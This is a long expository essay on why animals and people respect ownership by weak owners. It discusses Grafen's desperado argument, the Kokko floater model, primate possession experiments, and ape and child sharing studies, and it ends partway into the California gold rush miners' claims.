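Grafen's argument assumes that territories last a long time, that animals cannot breed without one, and that vacant territories are rare. If everybody respects owners under these conditions, an animal without a territory, which Grafen called a "desperado", will probably never breed and so has little to lose by fighting. C is then close to zero, while V is large, because whoever wins a territory can expect to keep it. The condition that C must exceed V therefore fails, and universal respect for ownership breaks down.

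A simple example, with figures that are not Grafen's, shows how this affects a weak owner. Suppose the loser of a fight always dies. An intruder that attacks gets the territory with probability w, and one that retreats and waits gets an equally good territory with probability q. The intruder should respect the owner only if q is greater than w, which is the condition C/V > w/(1 − w) in another form. Waiting therefore has to succeed more than half the time if the fighters are equal, and more than nine times in ten if the intruder would win nine fights in ten. If losers sometimes survive, the intruder risks less by fighting, so waiting has to succeed even more often.

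Grafen argued that an animal that will otherwise leave no offspring should fight even with a small chance of winning. Against such an intruder, even a strong owner cannot rely on looking strong and will have to fight for its territory. A weak owner is therefore safest where there is nearly enough for everyone.

Leimar and McNamara describe an extreme case in honeybees. Newly emerged queens fight to the death, although they are probably close relatives, because at most one can inherit the colony and a queen that withdrew would have no later chance to breed. Male fig wasps that emerge inside the same fig also fight dangerously. In a comparison of species, injuries were more severe where there were fewer females to compete for.

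Grafen's argument applies to any rule that makes some animals permanent losers. He called the differences behind such rules "divisive asymmetries". Adult size is one, because a small adult will never become large. Age is not divisive if the older animal wins, because young animals can expect to become old. If the younger animal won, old animals would lose every dispute for the rest of their lives, so they would have no reason to accept the rule.

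A later model gives a similar result for wealth. *Evolutionary routes to stable ownership* (2016) models equally strong individuals that leave each other's holdings alone but retaliate against theft. This strategy is stable if one side has moderately more than the other, but not if the difference is large enough. So an owner can lose its protection by having much more than its rival, as well as by being weak.

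Grafen's argument does not apply to speckled woods because none of his assumptions fits them well. A sunspot may be gone in two hours, new ones keep appearing, and males without one can still mate, though in the experiment by Bergman and colleagues they had about half as many matings as residents. An intruder that leaves a sunspot loses little, so respect for ownership could be stable in this species, even though later experiments suggest that it does not settle the contests. Grafen concluded that the bourgeois strategy can be stable only in disputes whose outcome matters little to the animals.

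Grafen suggested that owners of long-lasting territories seem to win so often because animals without a territory go from place to place, looking for a vacancy and finding out how strong the owners are. They would leave most places quickly, so an observer would record a series of victories for owners. Eventually each animal would fight in earnest, preferably against the weakest owner it had found. Because these animals respect strength rather than ownership, they may leave a weak owner's neighbours alone and still attack the weak owner.

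### How fighting creates vacancies

If desperate intruders fight, many will die, and those that wait will have fewer rivals for the next vacancy, so waiting may become the better choice again. Kokko and colleagues built a model that includes this effect. V and C are fixed in the basic hawk-dove game, but in this model they depend on how often everybody fights.

Each owner produces one offspring per unit of time, and every offspring starts life as a floater, an animal without a territory. Floaters replace owners that die and also visit occupied territories. At each visit, the owner and the floater separately decide whether they are willing to fight. If only one is willing, it gets the territory. If both are, they fight with equal chances of winning, and the loser dies with a fixed probability.

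One set of values that Kokko and colleagues used shows the effect most clearly. Owners and floaters die from causes other than fighting at a rate of 0.5 per unit of time, a floater visits ten occupied territories in that time, and half of those that lose a fight die. If owners always defend themselves, the model's equations give these results.

| How often floaters challenge owners | Floaters per territory | Chance of ever getting a territory by waiting | Chance by challenging every owner |
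|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 50% | 65% |
| One visit in ten | 0.5 | 67% | 67% |
| Every visit | 0.09 | 92% | 78% |

When no floater fights, competition for each vacancy is high, and a floater does better to challenge owners. If all of them fight, so many die that a floater does better to wait. The population settles in between, with floaters challenging owners on one visit in ten. Kokko and colleagues call this partial respect. It explains why floaters visit occupied territories at all, which would be strange if they always retreated.

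Owners face no such trade-off. When more floaters die in fights, fewer are left to challenge an owner, so an owner that defends its territory successfully is likely to keep it for longer. That gives owners more reason to fight. The same drop in floater numbers makes floaters more cautious, so "owner" and "intruder" are no longer interchangeable labels, as they were in the basic game.

Kokko and colleagues then randomly chose 1,000 sets of death rates, visiting rates and fighting risks, and started each population with everybody fighting. In 398 cases everybody went on fighting. In 592 the population evolved full or partial respect for owners, and in 10 it evolved the anti-bourgeois rule that owners give way. These are shares of possible parameter values, so they do not estimate how common each outcome is in nature. But the results show that respect can evolve in a population where everybody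 fights, even if owners are no stronger than intruders and value the territory no more than intruders do.

This model still includes Grafen's desperados. Populations tend to keep fighting if floaters die young, owners live long and floaters rarely find a territory, and also if fights are not very dangerous. Under those conditions, the deaths of other floaters do not improve a floater's prospects enough to make waiting worthwhile.

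### The rarity of intruders that always win

The ten anti-bourgeois cases occurred only under very unusual conditions. The death rate of owners from causes other than fighting was on average 44 times that of floaters, so an owner lost little by leaving. Maynard Smith had suggested that a rule of giving way to intruders would leave animals no time to breed, because each would keep displacing the next. The model allows for such chains of displacement, yet the rule is stable whenever full respect for owners is. Kokko and colleagues explain that the rule is rare because populations that begin by fighting seldom evolve it.

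American Scientist's *Animal Contests as Evolutionary Games* (1998) identifies only two species in which intruders reportedly displace owners as a rule: the goldeye, a fish observed in captivity, and *Oecobius civitas*, a tiny Mexican spider that lives in the dark on the undersides of rocks. The article recounts J. Wesley Burgess's report that a spider driven from its hiding place will often enter another spider's. The occupant does not attack but leaves to find a new one, and may displace a third spider in turn, until one of them finds an empty place.

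It is doubtful whether this is a real anti-bourgeois rule. The evidence is Burgess's account of what spiders do after a disturbance, which may differ from how they settle disputes at other times. The occupant may also leave because it can easily find another hiding place just as good, so it gives up very little. The *American Scientist* article describes a model in which giving way to intruders can spread if animals are likely to survive the search for another site and owners have little advantage in a fight. Spiders in that position would not be losing something valuable because they were weak.

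### Weak owners that intruders cannot recognise

Kokko and colleagues also let animals differ in strength. In one example, half of all offspring are strong and half are weak, and a strong animal always beats a weak one. Strong animals gradually accumulate as owners until 94 per cent of owners are strong, compared with 48 per cent of floaters. As a result, floaters challenge owners in about 23 per cent of encounters, compared with about 40 per cent when all animals are equally strong.

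Animals in this model know whether they are owners or floaters, but not how strong they or their opponents are. The percentages above imply that a typical floater would win about 27 per cent of its fights against owners in general, but about 74 per cent against weak owners. Because it cannot tell weak owners from strong ones, it challenges both equally often. Only 6 per cent of owners are weak, and they benefit because intruders treat every owner as though it were probably strong.

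The difference is large enough to determine whether an attack is worthwhile. With the earlier values of V = 4 and C = 10, a typical floater would lose 6.2 on average by attacking an owner of unknown strength that resists, but would gain about 0.4 by attacking one it knew to be weak. Even a strong floater that knew its own strength would leave an owner of unknown strength alone, because the owner would probably be equally strong and the floater would lose 2.6 on average by attacking. It would be certain to gain 4 by attacking an owner it knew to be weak.

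Mantis shrimps are a real example of owners that are protected because their weakness is hidden. They live in cavities in coral rubble, and a resident often threatens intruders with its claw-like limbs. Adams and Caldwell found that residents that had just moulted, and could not fight at all, threatened more often than others. Their threats often drove away intruders that would easily have won a fight. According to American Scientist, this works because an intruder cannot see whether a resident has recently moulted. In a model of these contests, the weakest and strongest residents threaten while those in between do not. A threat makes a resident more vulnerable if the intruder attacks anyway, but the weakest have no other way to keep their cavity.

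The moulted shrimps are close to the case of w = 1, since they would lose any fight. They can still keep what they have because most shrimps that threaten are able to fight, and the intruder leaves without finding out whether this one can. If intruders attacked more often, the bluff would fail.

Hidden weakness gives less protection when a contest is a test of endurance. Male damselflies compete for territories in long aerial contests, and the one with more fat usually wins (86 per cent of contests in pooled data from two sets of experiments). A damselfly cannot see its opponent's fat reserves, and may not judge the other's strength at all. In a model that fits this result, each male is ready to use up the same share of its reserves, so the thinner one reaches that limit first, whether or not its opponent knows it is weaker.

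If intruders can see which owners are weak, they can attack only those. A strong intruder then has no reason to spare a weak owner unless attacking would harm it in some way outside the fight, and even a weak intruder has an even chance of winning. Strong owners would be safer because intruders would stop challenging them by mistake, but weak owners would lose the protection of being indistinguishable from strong ones.

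Hiding their strength would not protect weak owners if most owners were weak. With V = 4 and C = 10, a strong intruder stays away from unknown owners only if at least 57 per cent of them are strong. Below that, it gains on average by attacking any owner it meets. Weak owners that form a recognisable group are also unprotected, however well each one hides its strength, because an intruder that can identify the group already knows it would win.

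## Baboons and macaques: dominant animals that leave a subordinate's possessions alone

Monkeys in stable groups know one another individually, and each usually knows which others it has to give way to. A low-ranking monkey therefore cannot pass for a strong one, as a newly moulted mantis shrimp can. Yet in several experiments dominant baboons and macaques left food or mates with subordinates, and these are the closest cases among animals to respect for weak owners. Hans Kummer, a Swiss primatologist who studied hamadryas baboons in the wild and in captivity, did much of this work.

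A subordinate animal may still be able to bite, run off with the food or call for help. The experiments are useful mainly because some of them removed one of these defences, or compared animals with and without it.

### Rival males and the female's choice

An adult male hamadryas baboon herds several females to keep them close, and researchers call him their owner. Families often look for food separately by day and gather on cliffs to sleep. Kummer knew a troop of 750 animals that shared one cliff, so males have many chances to take a female from another male.

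Dominant animals seldom try to take a subordinate's possessions. Kummer, Götz and Angst reported in 1974 that a male baboon that had seen a female paired with another male refrained from taking her. *Property in non-human primates* (Brosnan 2011), a review of the evidence on monkeys and apes, cites the same work as evidence that males do not try to mate with or claim females from one another's harems, even though the harems meet every day.

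The rival holds back after seeing who already has the female, which is consistent with the bourgeois strategy. But the risk of injury alone could explain his restraint, because adult males have long, sharp canine teeth and even an owner he would probably beat could seriously wound him.

In an experiment published in 1980, Bachmann and Kummer looked for other influences, using a colony of six males and six females. They first used choice tests to score how much each animal preferred each member of the opposite sex. They then tested trios of an owner, his female and a rival, and measured how far the rival respected the pair.

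Neither the rival's nor the owner's liking for the female had a detectable effect on the rival's respect for ownership. This is surprising because, in the hawk-dove model, an intruder has more reason to attack the more it values the prize. With so few animals, though, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Middle- and low-ranking rivals did show more respect when the female preferred her owner, but the two highest-ranking males did not follow this pattern.

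Bachmann and Kummer explained the result by what a rival would gain. He gains little by taking a female that strongly prefers her owner, because he would have to work hard to herd her and might lose her again. If she does not want her owner, a rival's attack may interrupt the owner's herding long enough for her to choose the rival.

A calculation with figures that are not Bachmann and Kummer's shows how much protection a female's reluctance could give. If V = 4 and C = 10, a rival should leave the pair alone as long as his chance of winning is below 0.71. If a reluctant female would leave him half the time, and herding her costs him 1, winning her is worth only 1 on average, and he should hold back until his chance of winning reaches 0.91. If herding cost more than 2, he should leave her alone even if he were certain to win. The outside cost, K, comes from the female here, so it could protect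 an owner who was unable to fight.

The experiment does not show that the female's preference protected weak owners. Respect that depended on her preference was clearest among the four lower-ranking males, which often had reason to fear the owner anyway. In a strict rank order of six males, a rival outranks the owner in 15 possible pairings, and the two top males are the rival in nine of these. The other four would face a higher-ranking owner in 14 of their 20 possible pairings.

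The lack of a correlation for the top two males could mean that they attacked regardless of the female's preference, or that they left every pair alone. Bachmann and Kummer thought the strategy was especially useful to males that could not rely on superior rank, which suggests that the top males relied on theirs. But there were only two such males, so their behaviour may have reflected individual temperament.

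The behaviour of the other four also has a simpler explanation. *Discussion of Kummer's (1995) book on the hamadryas baboon*, an online commentary with long quotations, includes Kummer's suggestion that rivals may have noticed only that an owner behaved "in a more determined way" when his female wanted him. If so, her preference protected the pair by making the owner look more dangerous. Bachmann and Kummer's correlation fits both explanations equally well.

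Evidence from ageing males suggests that respect for ownership does not survive real weakness. According to the same commentary, an old male loses his mane and sharp canines, and eventually he can no longer herd his females, which then accept new males. Males also sometimes steal females during chaotic fights between clans, when an owner presumably cannot herd and defend them at the same time. It is unclear in both cases how much of the change is due to the rivals and how much to the females, which often accept the new male.

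### Food held by males and by females

Food gives a cleaner test because it has no preference between owners. In 1985, Sigg and Falett reported experiments on hamadryas baboons in which dominant males respected subordinate males' possession of food. Kanngiesser, Rossano and colleagues (2020) point out in *Children, but not great apes, respect ownership* that this respect did not appear in pairs that included a female.

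We would expect this difference if dominant animals hold back for fear of injury. A subordinate male has the same weapons as a dominant one, and his bite could do harm that far outweighs the value of a piece of food. If the harm from an injury were 20 times the value of the food, a dominant male should leave the food alone unless he expected to win more than 95 per cent of fights. A female hamadryas has much smaller canines, so a male that takes her food has little to fear. A female that takes food from another female also has little to fear, even if the two are evenly matched.

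The males may instead have had a rule that applied only among themselves. Brosnan suggests that hamadryas baboons came to respect possession so readily because their most valuable possessions, the females, are nearby but not in the owner's grip. Such a rule might well extend from females to food, and it would apply to males because they own the harems. It would not protect females, the weaker owners.

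Respect for ownership doesn't always protect food in the wild either. According to the online commentary, in most of the hunts in Kummer's book an adult male stole the prey from the animal that caught it and ate it alone. Meat is rare and a whole hare is a large meal, so V may have been higher than in the experiments. The males may also have been robbing females and young animals, which would fit Sigg and Falett's result.

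Rhesus macaques show a similar difference between the sexes. *Origins of possession behaviors in rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta)*, a University of Michigan poster by Ogunneye, Muñoz and Rosati, describes two studies of 53 adults living semi-free on Cayo Santiago, Puerto Rico. The first measured whether a monkey could get exclusive possession of a valuable resource within its social group. Males and females were about equally likely to do so, but males kept the resource for longer. Another monkey displaced the possessor in 36 per cent of cases for males and 27 per cent for females.

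In the second study, the researchers tested monkeys in pairs and recorded whether one interfered with the other's possession. Males were generally less likely to respect possession, and monkeys of either sex respected it more often when the possessor was male. The researchers had expected signs of social status, such as sex, to make no difference. Both differences favored the sex that can do more damage, since adult male rhesus macaques are larger than females and have longer canines. But sex is only a rough guide to strength, and a male and a female may also differ in rank or number of allies.

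In both species, possession gave the least protection to the animals least able to hurt a thief. Neither result therefore supports the idea that monkeys respect possession regardless of who the possessor is.

### Raisins that the owner can carry away

Kummer and Marina Cords tested long-tailed macaques with tubes of raisins in an experiment published in 1991. A dominant monkey usually left a subordinate's tube alone if the subordinate was holding it and could carry it away, but not if the subordinate was merely close to it. When the experimenters fixed the tube to the floor, the dominant monkey typically took control of it, even if the subordinate was holding it.

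Dominant monkeys took fixed tubes from subordinates but left movable ones alone. Both kinds held the same raisins, and their owners were equally able to bite, so fear of a bite cannot easily explain the difference unless a monkey fights harder for a tube it can move. The obvious difference between the tubes is that an owner can run away with a movable one.

Running away with the tube could protect an owner that had no chance of winning a fight. Suppose the raisins are worth 4 and the effort of a chase cancels out 1 of that. A dominant monkey certain to win any fight should still leave the tube alone if it would catch the owner less than one time in four. If the tube is fixed in place, the owner can flee only by leaving the raisins behind, and the dominant monkey gets them with almost no effort. Escape is therefore an alternative to fighting only when a weak owner can take its possessions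 with it, and it would not protect land, a nest or a fixed store of food.

Another of Kummer and Cords's tests is harder to interpret. They attached a long string to the tube, so that part of the string trailed beyond the owner's immediate surroundings. The owner could still carry the tube, but dominant monkeys stopped respecting its possession. A dominant monkey might have found it easier to catch an owner by grabbing the string. Or the monkeys may have treated a thing as somebody's possession only if all of it moved with that individual, without working out who would win a chase.

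These explanations are compatible. If portable things have usually been hard to steal, selection or learning could have given monkeys a rule of leaving them alone. A monkey following this rule might respect even an owner it could catch. The experiment did not test this, because its subordinates kept the protection when they could carry the whole tube freely and lost it when something hindered them.

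### Screams that bring help

Kummer and Cords also found that dominant monkeys challenged older possessors more often than younger ones. According to Brosnan, their explanation is that older monkeys are less likely to scream and so attract support. Fear of the owner would produce the opposite pattern, because young monkeys are smaller and weaker, unless the older possessors were past their prime. On their explanation, the threat to the taker would come from other monkeys that support the owner.

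Kummer and Cords took this as evidence of a norm supporting possessors. Showing that would require knowing whether the helpers cared who had the tube. Monkeys may help a screaming relative in any quarrel, even when the relative is the thief. A dominant animal would then have the same reason to hold back, but the protection would go to individuals with allies, whether or not they owned anything, and a low-ranking monkey without relatives nearby would get none.

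Kummer also noticed that mothers in the colony of long-tailed macaques took food by force only from their own young, which suggests the same thing. Infants are about as weak as owners can be, so their own strength does not explain why these females did not rob other mothers' infants. Perhaps the females held back because they would have had to deal with the infant's mother, whereas an infant robbed by its own mother had lost its main defender. But this was not an experiment, and mothers may simply have had more opportunities to take food from their own young.

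Among ravens, third parties do seem to defend possession itself. Brosnan cites the biologist Bernd Heinrich's report that uninvolved ravens attack birds that steal from others, and that a raven holding an item can expect to keep it even when a larger or more dominant one approaches. If it is these attacks that deter thieves, the possessor's own strength doesn't matter. However, Brosnan notes that animals usually help this way only when the item is in an individual's current possession. Animals cannot report a theft afterwards, so a helper has to see it happen.

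Dominant animals may also leave a subordinate's possessions alone to keep the owner as a grooming or mating partner, a suggestion by the primatologist Frans de Waal that Brosnan mentions. This could protect an owner that could not fight, flee or summon help, as long as the dominant animal valued the owner's company more than the possession. None of Kummer's experiments distinguished this explanation from the others.

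A field study of wild Guinea baboons, close relatives of the hamadryas, gives it some support. According to the Leibniz Association's *Guinea baboons share meat according to fixed social rules*, William O'Hearn and colleagues found that a baboon was more likely to get meat if it had a strong relationship with the holder. The holder did not offer the meat, but usually ate some and left the rest for another to take. Discover Wildlife reports that peaceful transfers happened almost entirely within the closest social units, which consist of a male, his females and their young. Scavenging and stealing were more common between baboons with weaker relationships.

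So animals with a relationship to lose stole less. They also had less need to steal, because the holder was more willing to let them have some. The study fits de Waal's idea but does not show that the risk of losing a partner restrained them.

### Owners that let go or look away

Everything so far concerns possession, which is physical control of a thing. Ownership is a claim that others respect even when the owner is absent or not holding the thing, and it matters more to a weak owner, who cannot guard everything all the time.

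Hamadryas baboons come closest to respecting the possessions of an owner that cannot fight back. Brosnan reports that in Sigg and Falett's work, a baboon only had to be near an object for others to respect its possession, and that in some cases the memory of an earlier possession may have been enough. The macaques with the raisin tubes did not respect possession to this extent. But a baboon that had put down its food could still come back and fight for it, and a rival that remembered whose food it was had reason to expect this.

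Kummer's baboons seem to have respected ownership less when they thought they could avoid notice. In an experiment on whether females stayed faithful, males did not hold back from another male's female. A male usually yawns loudly when a female begins to groom him, but these males opened their mouths silently. If they were trying not to alert the owner, their restraint at other times probably depended on the risk that he would find out.

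Russ, Comins and colleagues (2010), in *Recognizing and respecting claims over resources in free-ranging rhesus monkeys, Macaca mulatta*, tested how much the owner's attention matters. They let rhesus monkeys choose between two pieces of food, with a human experimenter as the competitor, and varied how the experimenter was connected to the food.

| What the competitor did | What the monkeys did |
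|---|---|
| Kept a physical connection to one piece of food | Respected the claim |
| Let go of the food for a time, but stayed close and kept watching it | Respected the claim |
| Kept the connection but paid attention elsewhere | No longer respected the claim |
| Had a connection to one piece but stood near the other | Chose each about equally often |

Whether the person was looking at the food therefore mattered more than whether they were holding it. A person watching from nearby can quickly grab the food back, but one looking elsewhere may react too late, even with a hand on it. The monkeys behaved as if they were judging how likely the person was to stop them. They might also have taken attention as a sign that the person still wanted the food. Because the person was much larger than the monkeys, the experiment provides little direct evidence about weak owners, but a weak owner would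 benefit little from a claim that lapses when the owner looks away.

Kanngiesser and colleagues object that in the earlier experiments on baboons and long-tailed macaques, the animals could touch both the food and each other. A dominant animal may therefore have held back because it feared immediate retaliation, or because the possessor could escape with the food. In a later commentary, *The missing link?*, Kanngiesser (2023) concludes that there is evidence that non-human primates have a psychology of possession, based on competition for resources, but not that they have a psychology of ownership.

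The objection applies most strongly to the results that look most like respect for the weak, because those owners could still respond. Sigg and Falett's subordinate males could bite, and Kummer and Cords's macaques could run or scream. When the raisin tube was fixed in place, the dominant monkeys usually took it. To test whether an animal would respect an owner that could do nothing to it, an experimenter would have to keep the two apart and put the food where the owner could not hold it or carry it off.

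## Apes and four-year-olds: taking when the owner cannot retaliate

Kanngiesser and colleagues ran such an experiment with chimpanzees and bonobos at Leipzig Zoo, and then a similar one with four-year-old children. For 45 seconds at a time, the owner could not bite, run off with the food or reach it. A taker was therefore certain to succeed (w = 1), so only consequences outside the contest or the taker's own scruples could protect the food.

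### Food that neither ape was holding

Two apes sat in separate rooms with an apparatus between them. Each used a stick to push two pieces of food along transparent tubes until they dropped onto sliding trays in the middle. The experimenters had wrapped one ape's food in blue paper and the other's in red, to help the apes keep track of who had worked for what. Either ape could then use strings to pull the trays to its own side. In some trials the experimenters gave both apes access at once, but in the main test they let one ape reach all four pieces 45 seconds before the other.

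Eight chimpanzees and seven bonobos took part, nearly all of them twice with different partners, making 14 pairs. When one ape had to wait, the other took all four pieces in 95 per cent of trials with chimpanzees and 85 per cent with bonobos. When both had access at once, they got two pieces each in 70 per cent of bonobo trials and 39 per cent of chimpanzee trials. But the apes took their partner's pieces about as often as their own, so these equal shares were not a sign of respect for ownership.

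The two apes in a pair always differed in rank, according to their keepers, but the owner's rank had no detectable effect on whether it kept its food. Each ape went first in half of the delayed trials, so even if dominant chimpanzees took everything at every opportunity, subordinates must have done so in about 90 per cent of theirs. For bonobos the figure is at least 70 per cent. Although a wall separated the partners during the trials, they lived in the same group, and a dominant owner could have taken revenge later. This evidently did not deter many subordinates.

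Kanngiesser and colleagues think the result casts serious doubt on the idea that humans share an evolved predisposition for ownership with other animals. It is good evidence against a rule of leaving alone whatever others have worked for, regardless of the consequences, but it doesn't count against the bourgeois strategy. No fight was possible in this experiment, so an ape that normally respects possession because it fears being bitten would also have taken the food.

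The apes may also not have realised that the food belonged to anyone, since a chimpanzee may not see pushing a pellet along a tube as a claim to it. Even with both sides open, the apes showed no preference for their own pieces. The owner loses the food whether or not the taker recognises the claim. The sample was also small and selective. Another 15 chimpanzees began the training, but 12 were unwilling to take part and three did not pass.

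Another difficulty is that the apes had nothing to gain from a truce. Each session had four trials, and in the delayed sessions each ape went first in two.

| | Partner leaves your food alone | Partner takes everything |
|---|---|---|
| **You leave your partner's food alone** | 8 | 4 |
| **You take everything** | 12 | 8 |

An ape that takes everything gets four more pieces than one that holds back, whatever its partner does. Two apes that always take everything get 8 pieces each, the same as two that always hold back. Outside the laboratory, mutual respect can save both sides a fight or the trouble of guarding their things, but it had no such benefit in this experiment. The experiment therefore shows that the apes did not respect ownership when there was no reward for doing so. It does not show whether they could learn to respect it if both sides benefited.

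### The same test with gummy bears

The children had just as little to gain from holding back. Kanngiesser and colleagues tested 28 of them, in 14 same-sex pairs, from six kindergartens in one city in eastern Germany. Most came from middle-class families. They worked for gummy bears in small containers marked with green or blue dots, and a stop sign and an hourglass showed which child had to wait. The experimenter avoided words such as "yours" so that the children had to decide for themselves who owned which gummy bears.

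The child who went first took everything in only 4 per cent of the delayed trials. On average, 94 per cent of what children retrieved in these trials was their own, compared with 93 per cent when both could start at once. Across both conditions, children took something of their partner's in 32 of 224 trials, and handed it back in 18 of them.

The researchers also judged which child in each pair was dominant by putting a toy phone in a box between the two, noting who took it first and who played with it longer, and asking the kindergarten teachers. Subordinate owners lost no more than dominant ones. But there was so little taking that an effect of dominance would have been hard to detect, and a child who usually gets the toy first is not necessarily much stronger than the other.

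The children's reason for holding back is less clear. Each had earned two of the four containers, so a child who wanted equal shares would have behaved the same way as one who respected ownership. Kanngiesser and colleagues favour the ownership explanation because about 60 per cent of the children's relevant remarks were about what belonged to whom, and almost none mentioned fairness. This is reasonable evidence, but a four-year-old can want equal shares without using the word "fair". Some children also told their partner which colour to take, as if explaining the rules of a game.

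Engelmann and Tomasello (2019) argue instead that when goods are divided, children care less about the goods than about being treated with equal respect, and will accept an unequal result if everybody had an equal chance. On this view, a child might leave the partner's gummy bears alone because taking them would insult the partner.

Whether children respect ownership or only want equal shares would matter to an owner who had more than others, since a wish for equal shares would not protect the surplus. Kanngiesser and colleagues suggest separating the two motives by having one child earn three containers and the other child earn one. They predict that German children would mostly respect the unequal holdings, but think children from societies with very strong norms of equal sharing might not.

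### What a child could lose by taking

Kanngiesser and colleagues describe human ownership as a cooperative arrangement in which people leave one another's property alone on condition that others do the same. The children's behaviour fits this description, but they also had more immediate reasons to be careful. Unlike the apes, they were in the same room as their partner, who could watch and complain. The partners belonged to the same kindergarten group and would keep seeing each other. The experimenter turned her back while they pulled the trays, but she stayed in the room and had already told them not to switch sides. Children who expected a quarrel or a scolding had a reason to hold back even if they cared nothing about ownership, and that reason only had to outweigh the appeal of two containers of gummy bears.

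One way to test this explanation is to send the partner away. In *Children's respect for ownership across diverse societies*, Kanngiesser, Rossano and colleagues (2019) did this with 152 children aged five to seven from four societies, including groups in Germany, Kenya and Namibia. They gave each child one side of an apparatus and marked the resources with colours. Most children took only their own things when the partner was present. Some children in every society still did so when the partner was absent, but how strongly children respected ownership varied considerably between societies.

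So a watching partner cannot be the only reason for respect, although an absent partner may still find out later that something is missing. The variation counts against the idea that human beings respect ownership by nature. It suggests that the safety of an absent owner's things depends partly on what the people nearby have learned.

Children also have to learn who counts as the owner. Preschoolers in Western countries often assume that a thing belongs to whoever had it first, and some psychologists have suggested this assumption is innate. Kanngiesser, Rossano and Tomasello (2015), in *Late emergence of the first possession heuristic*, showed 112 Kikuyu children in Kenya, aged five to nine, videos of two women passing an object between them. The older the children were, the more they relied on who had the object first.

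Takers can also face penalties from people who have no stake in the dispute. In *Young children's understanding of violations of property rights*, Rossano, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011) had an actor take an object and try to throw it away. The object belonged to the actor, to the watching child or to somebody else. Two- and three-year-olds both protested often when the object was their own. Only the three-year-olds protested more when it was somebody else's than when it was the actor's, so by that age children object to a violation that does not harm them.

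Three-year-olds will even defend an owner's right to let somebody else use a thing. In an experiment by Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2013), they protested when someone interfered with that permission. The person they defended did not own the object, so the children were not just siding with whoever held it.

Unlike ravens, children can also report a theft afterwards, so a taker may face consequences from people who were not there, even if the owner is weak. In *Three-year-old children intervene in third-party moral transgressions* (Vaish, Missana and Tomasello, 2011), three-year-olds protested while an actor harmed somebody who was away. When the victim came back, they told on the actor and were kind to the victim.

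Protesting in a laboratory carries little risk, because nobody is likely to hit back. A stricter test is whether people will give something up to punish a wrongdoer. McAuliffe, Bangayan and colleagues (2025) gave 535 children aged 5 to 15 this test in *Across six societies children engage in costly third-party punishment of unfair sharing*. Children in all six societies were willing to make a sacrifice to punish unfair sharing. Refusing to share is not the same as stealing, but the study shows that children will give something up to punish a wrong done to someone else.

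Kanngiesser and colleagues suggest that bystanders like these may explain why humans have ownership and apes do not. Chimpanzees punish those who have wronged them, but there is no conclusive evidence that they punish on behalf of others. The explanation is plausible, but the gummy bear experiment did not test it, because the researchers did not vary whether anyone would punish a taker. Bystanders protect an owner only if the taker has reason to fear them. A child who takes a classmate's sweets can expect trouble from adults, but a taker too strong for the whole group to punish would have less reason to care who protested.

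### When the non-owner is bigger

In these experiments, the child who had to wait was helpless only because of a stop sign. Other studies have looked at what children expect when the owner is smaller than the rival.

Infants seem to notice size before ownership. *Infants Use Physical Size, but Not First Possession, to Predict the Outcome* reports six studies of 227 infants. The infants expected a larger character to win a territorial dispute against a smaller intruder, but did not expect anyone to give way to whoever was there first.

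Nor did infants prefer owners to thieves. Fonn, Zahl and Thomsen (2025), in *Do Infants Prefer Owners over Thieves?*, showed infants aged 10 to 13 months a tug-of-war between a puppet that owned a box and one that tried to take it, then let them reach for either puppet. The owner was the choice of 17 of 34 infants when the thief had won and 15 of 32 when the owner had won. The infants may not have understood that the box belonged to one of the puppets, so the study cannot show that they were indifferent to ownership. But it does not support the idea that humans are born disliking people who take others' things.

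By the age of six, children consider both size and ownership when predicting who will win a fight. In *Not by Strength Alone*, Pietraszewski and Shaw (2015) told short stories to children aged six to eight about cardboard dolls that fought over an object, and asked who would win. In the ownership stories, one doll was holding the object and accidentally dropped it before the fight. The larger dolls were 25 per cent bigger than the smaller ones. Each figure below comes from 35 children, and a range means that the researchers asked more than one group.

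| First side | Second side | Children who expected the first side to win |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Non-owner of the same size | 86–89% |
| Small child | Large child | 9–14% |
| Small owner | Large non-owner | 40% |
| Small, hungry owner | Large non-owner who has just eaten | 71% |
| Two small children | One large child | 63% |

Owning the toy raised the share of children who expected the small child to win from about one in ten to four in ten. That is a large increase, but most still expected the bigger child to win, and with only 35 answers the 40 per cent could easily reflect an even split. Ownership helped only in a fight over the thing owned. When a doll with a toy fought over a candy bar that belonged to nobody, 34 per cent expected it to win, so the children did not simply think of owners as winners.

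Pietraszewski and Shaw compare these answers with the war of attrition, in which strength and need can make up for each other. The small owner became the clear favourite only when it was also much hungrier than its rival, which fits Parker and Rubenstein's analysis of that game. Most children also expected two small allies to beat one large child, but the majority was again small enough to be chance.

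The children were apparently predicting what would happen rather than saying what ought to. As Pietraszewski and Shaw point out, children choosing the rightful winner should have favoured the owner whatever its size. But the researchers avoided provoking real fights for ethical reasons, so the children's answers do not show how often bigger children take things from smaller ones. A doll 25 per cent larger is also a modest threat. If children weigh ownership against strength, they would presumably expect ownership to count for less against a much stronger rival.

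These predictions are compatible with the four-year-olds' restraint. The stories begin with a fight, so the larger child has already decided not to respect the smaller one's ownership. In the gummy bear experiment, most children never made that decision, and the owner's strength was not a factor.

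## Gold miners and laboratory foragers: property without a state

Unlike the children in these experiments, who had adults nearby, the men who went to California to dig for gold in 1848 had almost nobody who could stop a thief. The United States had just taken the territory from Mexico. Ten days after the two countries signed the peace treaty, the military governor, Colonel Mason, abolished the Mexican rules for acquiring mining rights and did not replace them. He could hardly have enforced new rules anyway, because soldiers paid $7 a month were deserting to the goldfields. Until 1866, the miners were legally trespassers on federal land.

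Even so, within two years the miners were marking out plots, defending them and selling them to one another. In *The California Gold Rush*, Umbeck (1977) used diaries, letters and nearly 200 of the miners' agreements to reconstruct how this happened.

### From open ground to measured claims

In 1848 nobody owned a particular piece of the goldfields. Two to four men usually worked together at a cradle, a rocking box that washed gold out of dirt, and divided the gold evenly. Nearly every miner carried a gun, yet when Mason toured the area in July he reported that there had been no thefts or robberies. Umbeck argues that this was because moving on was easier than fighting. In six months the known goldfields had grown from the area around one sawmill to more than 10,000 square miles. Like Davies's butterflies, which could usually find another patch of sunlight, the miners could usually find another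 place to dig, so their good behaviour is weak evidence of how they would treat the owner of something scarce.

John Sutter, who owned the sawmill, did have something scarce to protect. He asked miners for up to half of the gold they found nearby, although Mason had refused to grant him the land. They paid something at first, but Sutter later reduced his share to a third, then gave it up when a party from Oregon refused to pay. His workers had been leaving to look for gold, so he probably had few people to help him collect.

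Around 40,000 people arrived by sea in 1849, and good ground became scarce. Near Nevada City, the first party to enter a ravine used to get all of it. One miner recalled that as the population grew, the miners held a meeting and replaced this rule with claims 30 feet square.

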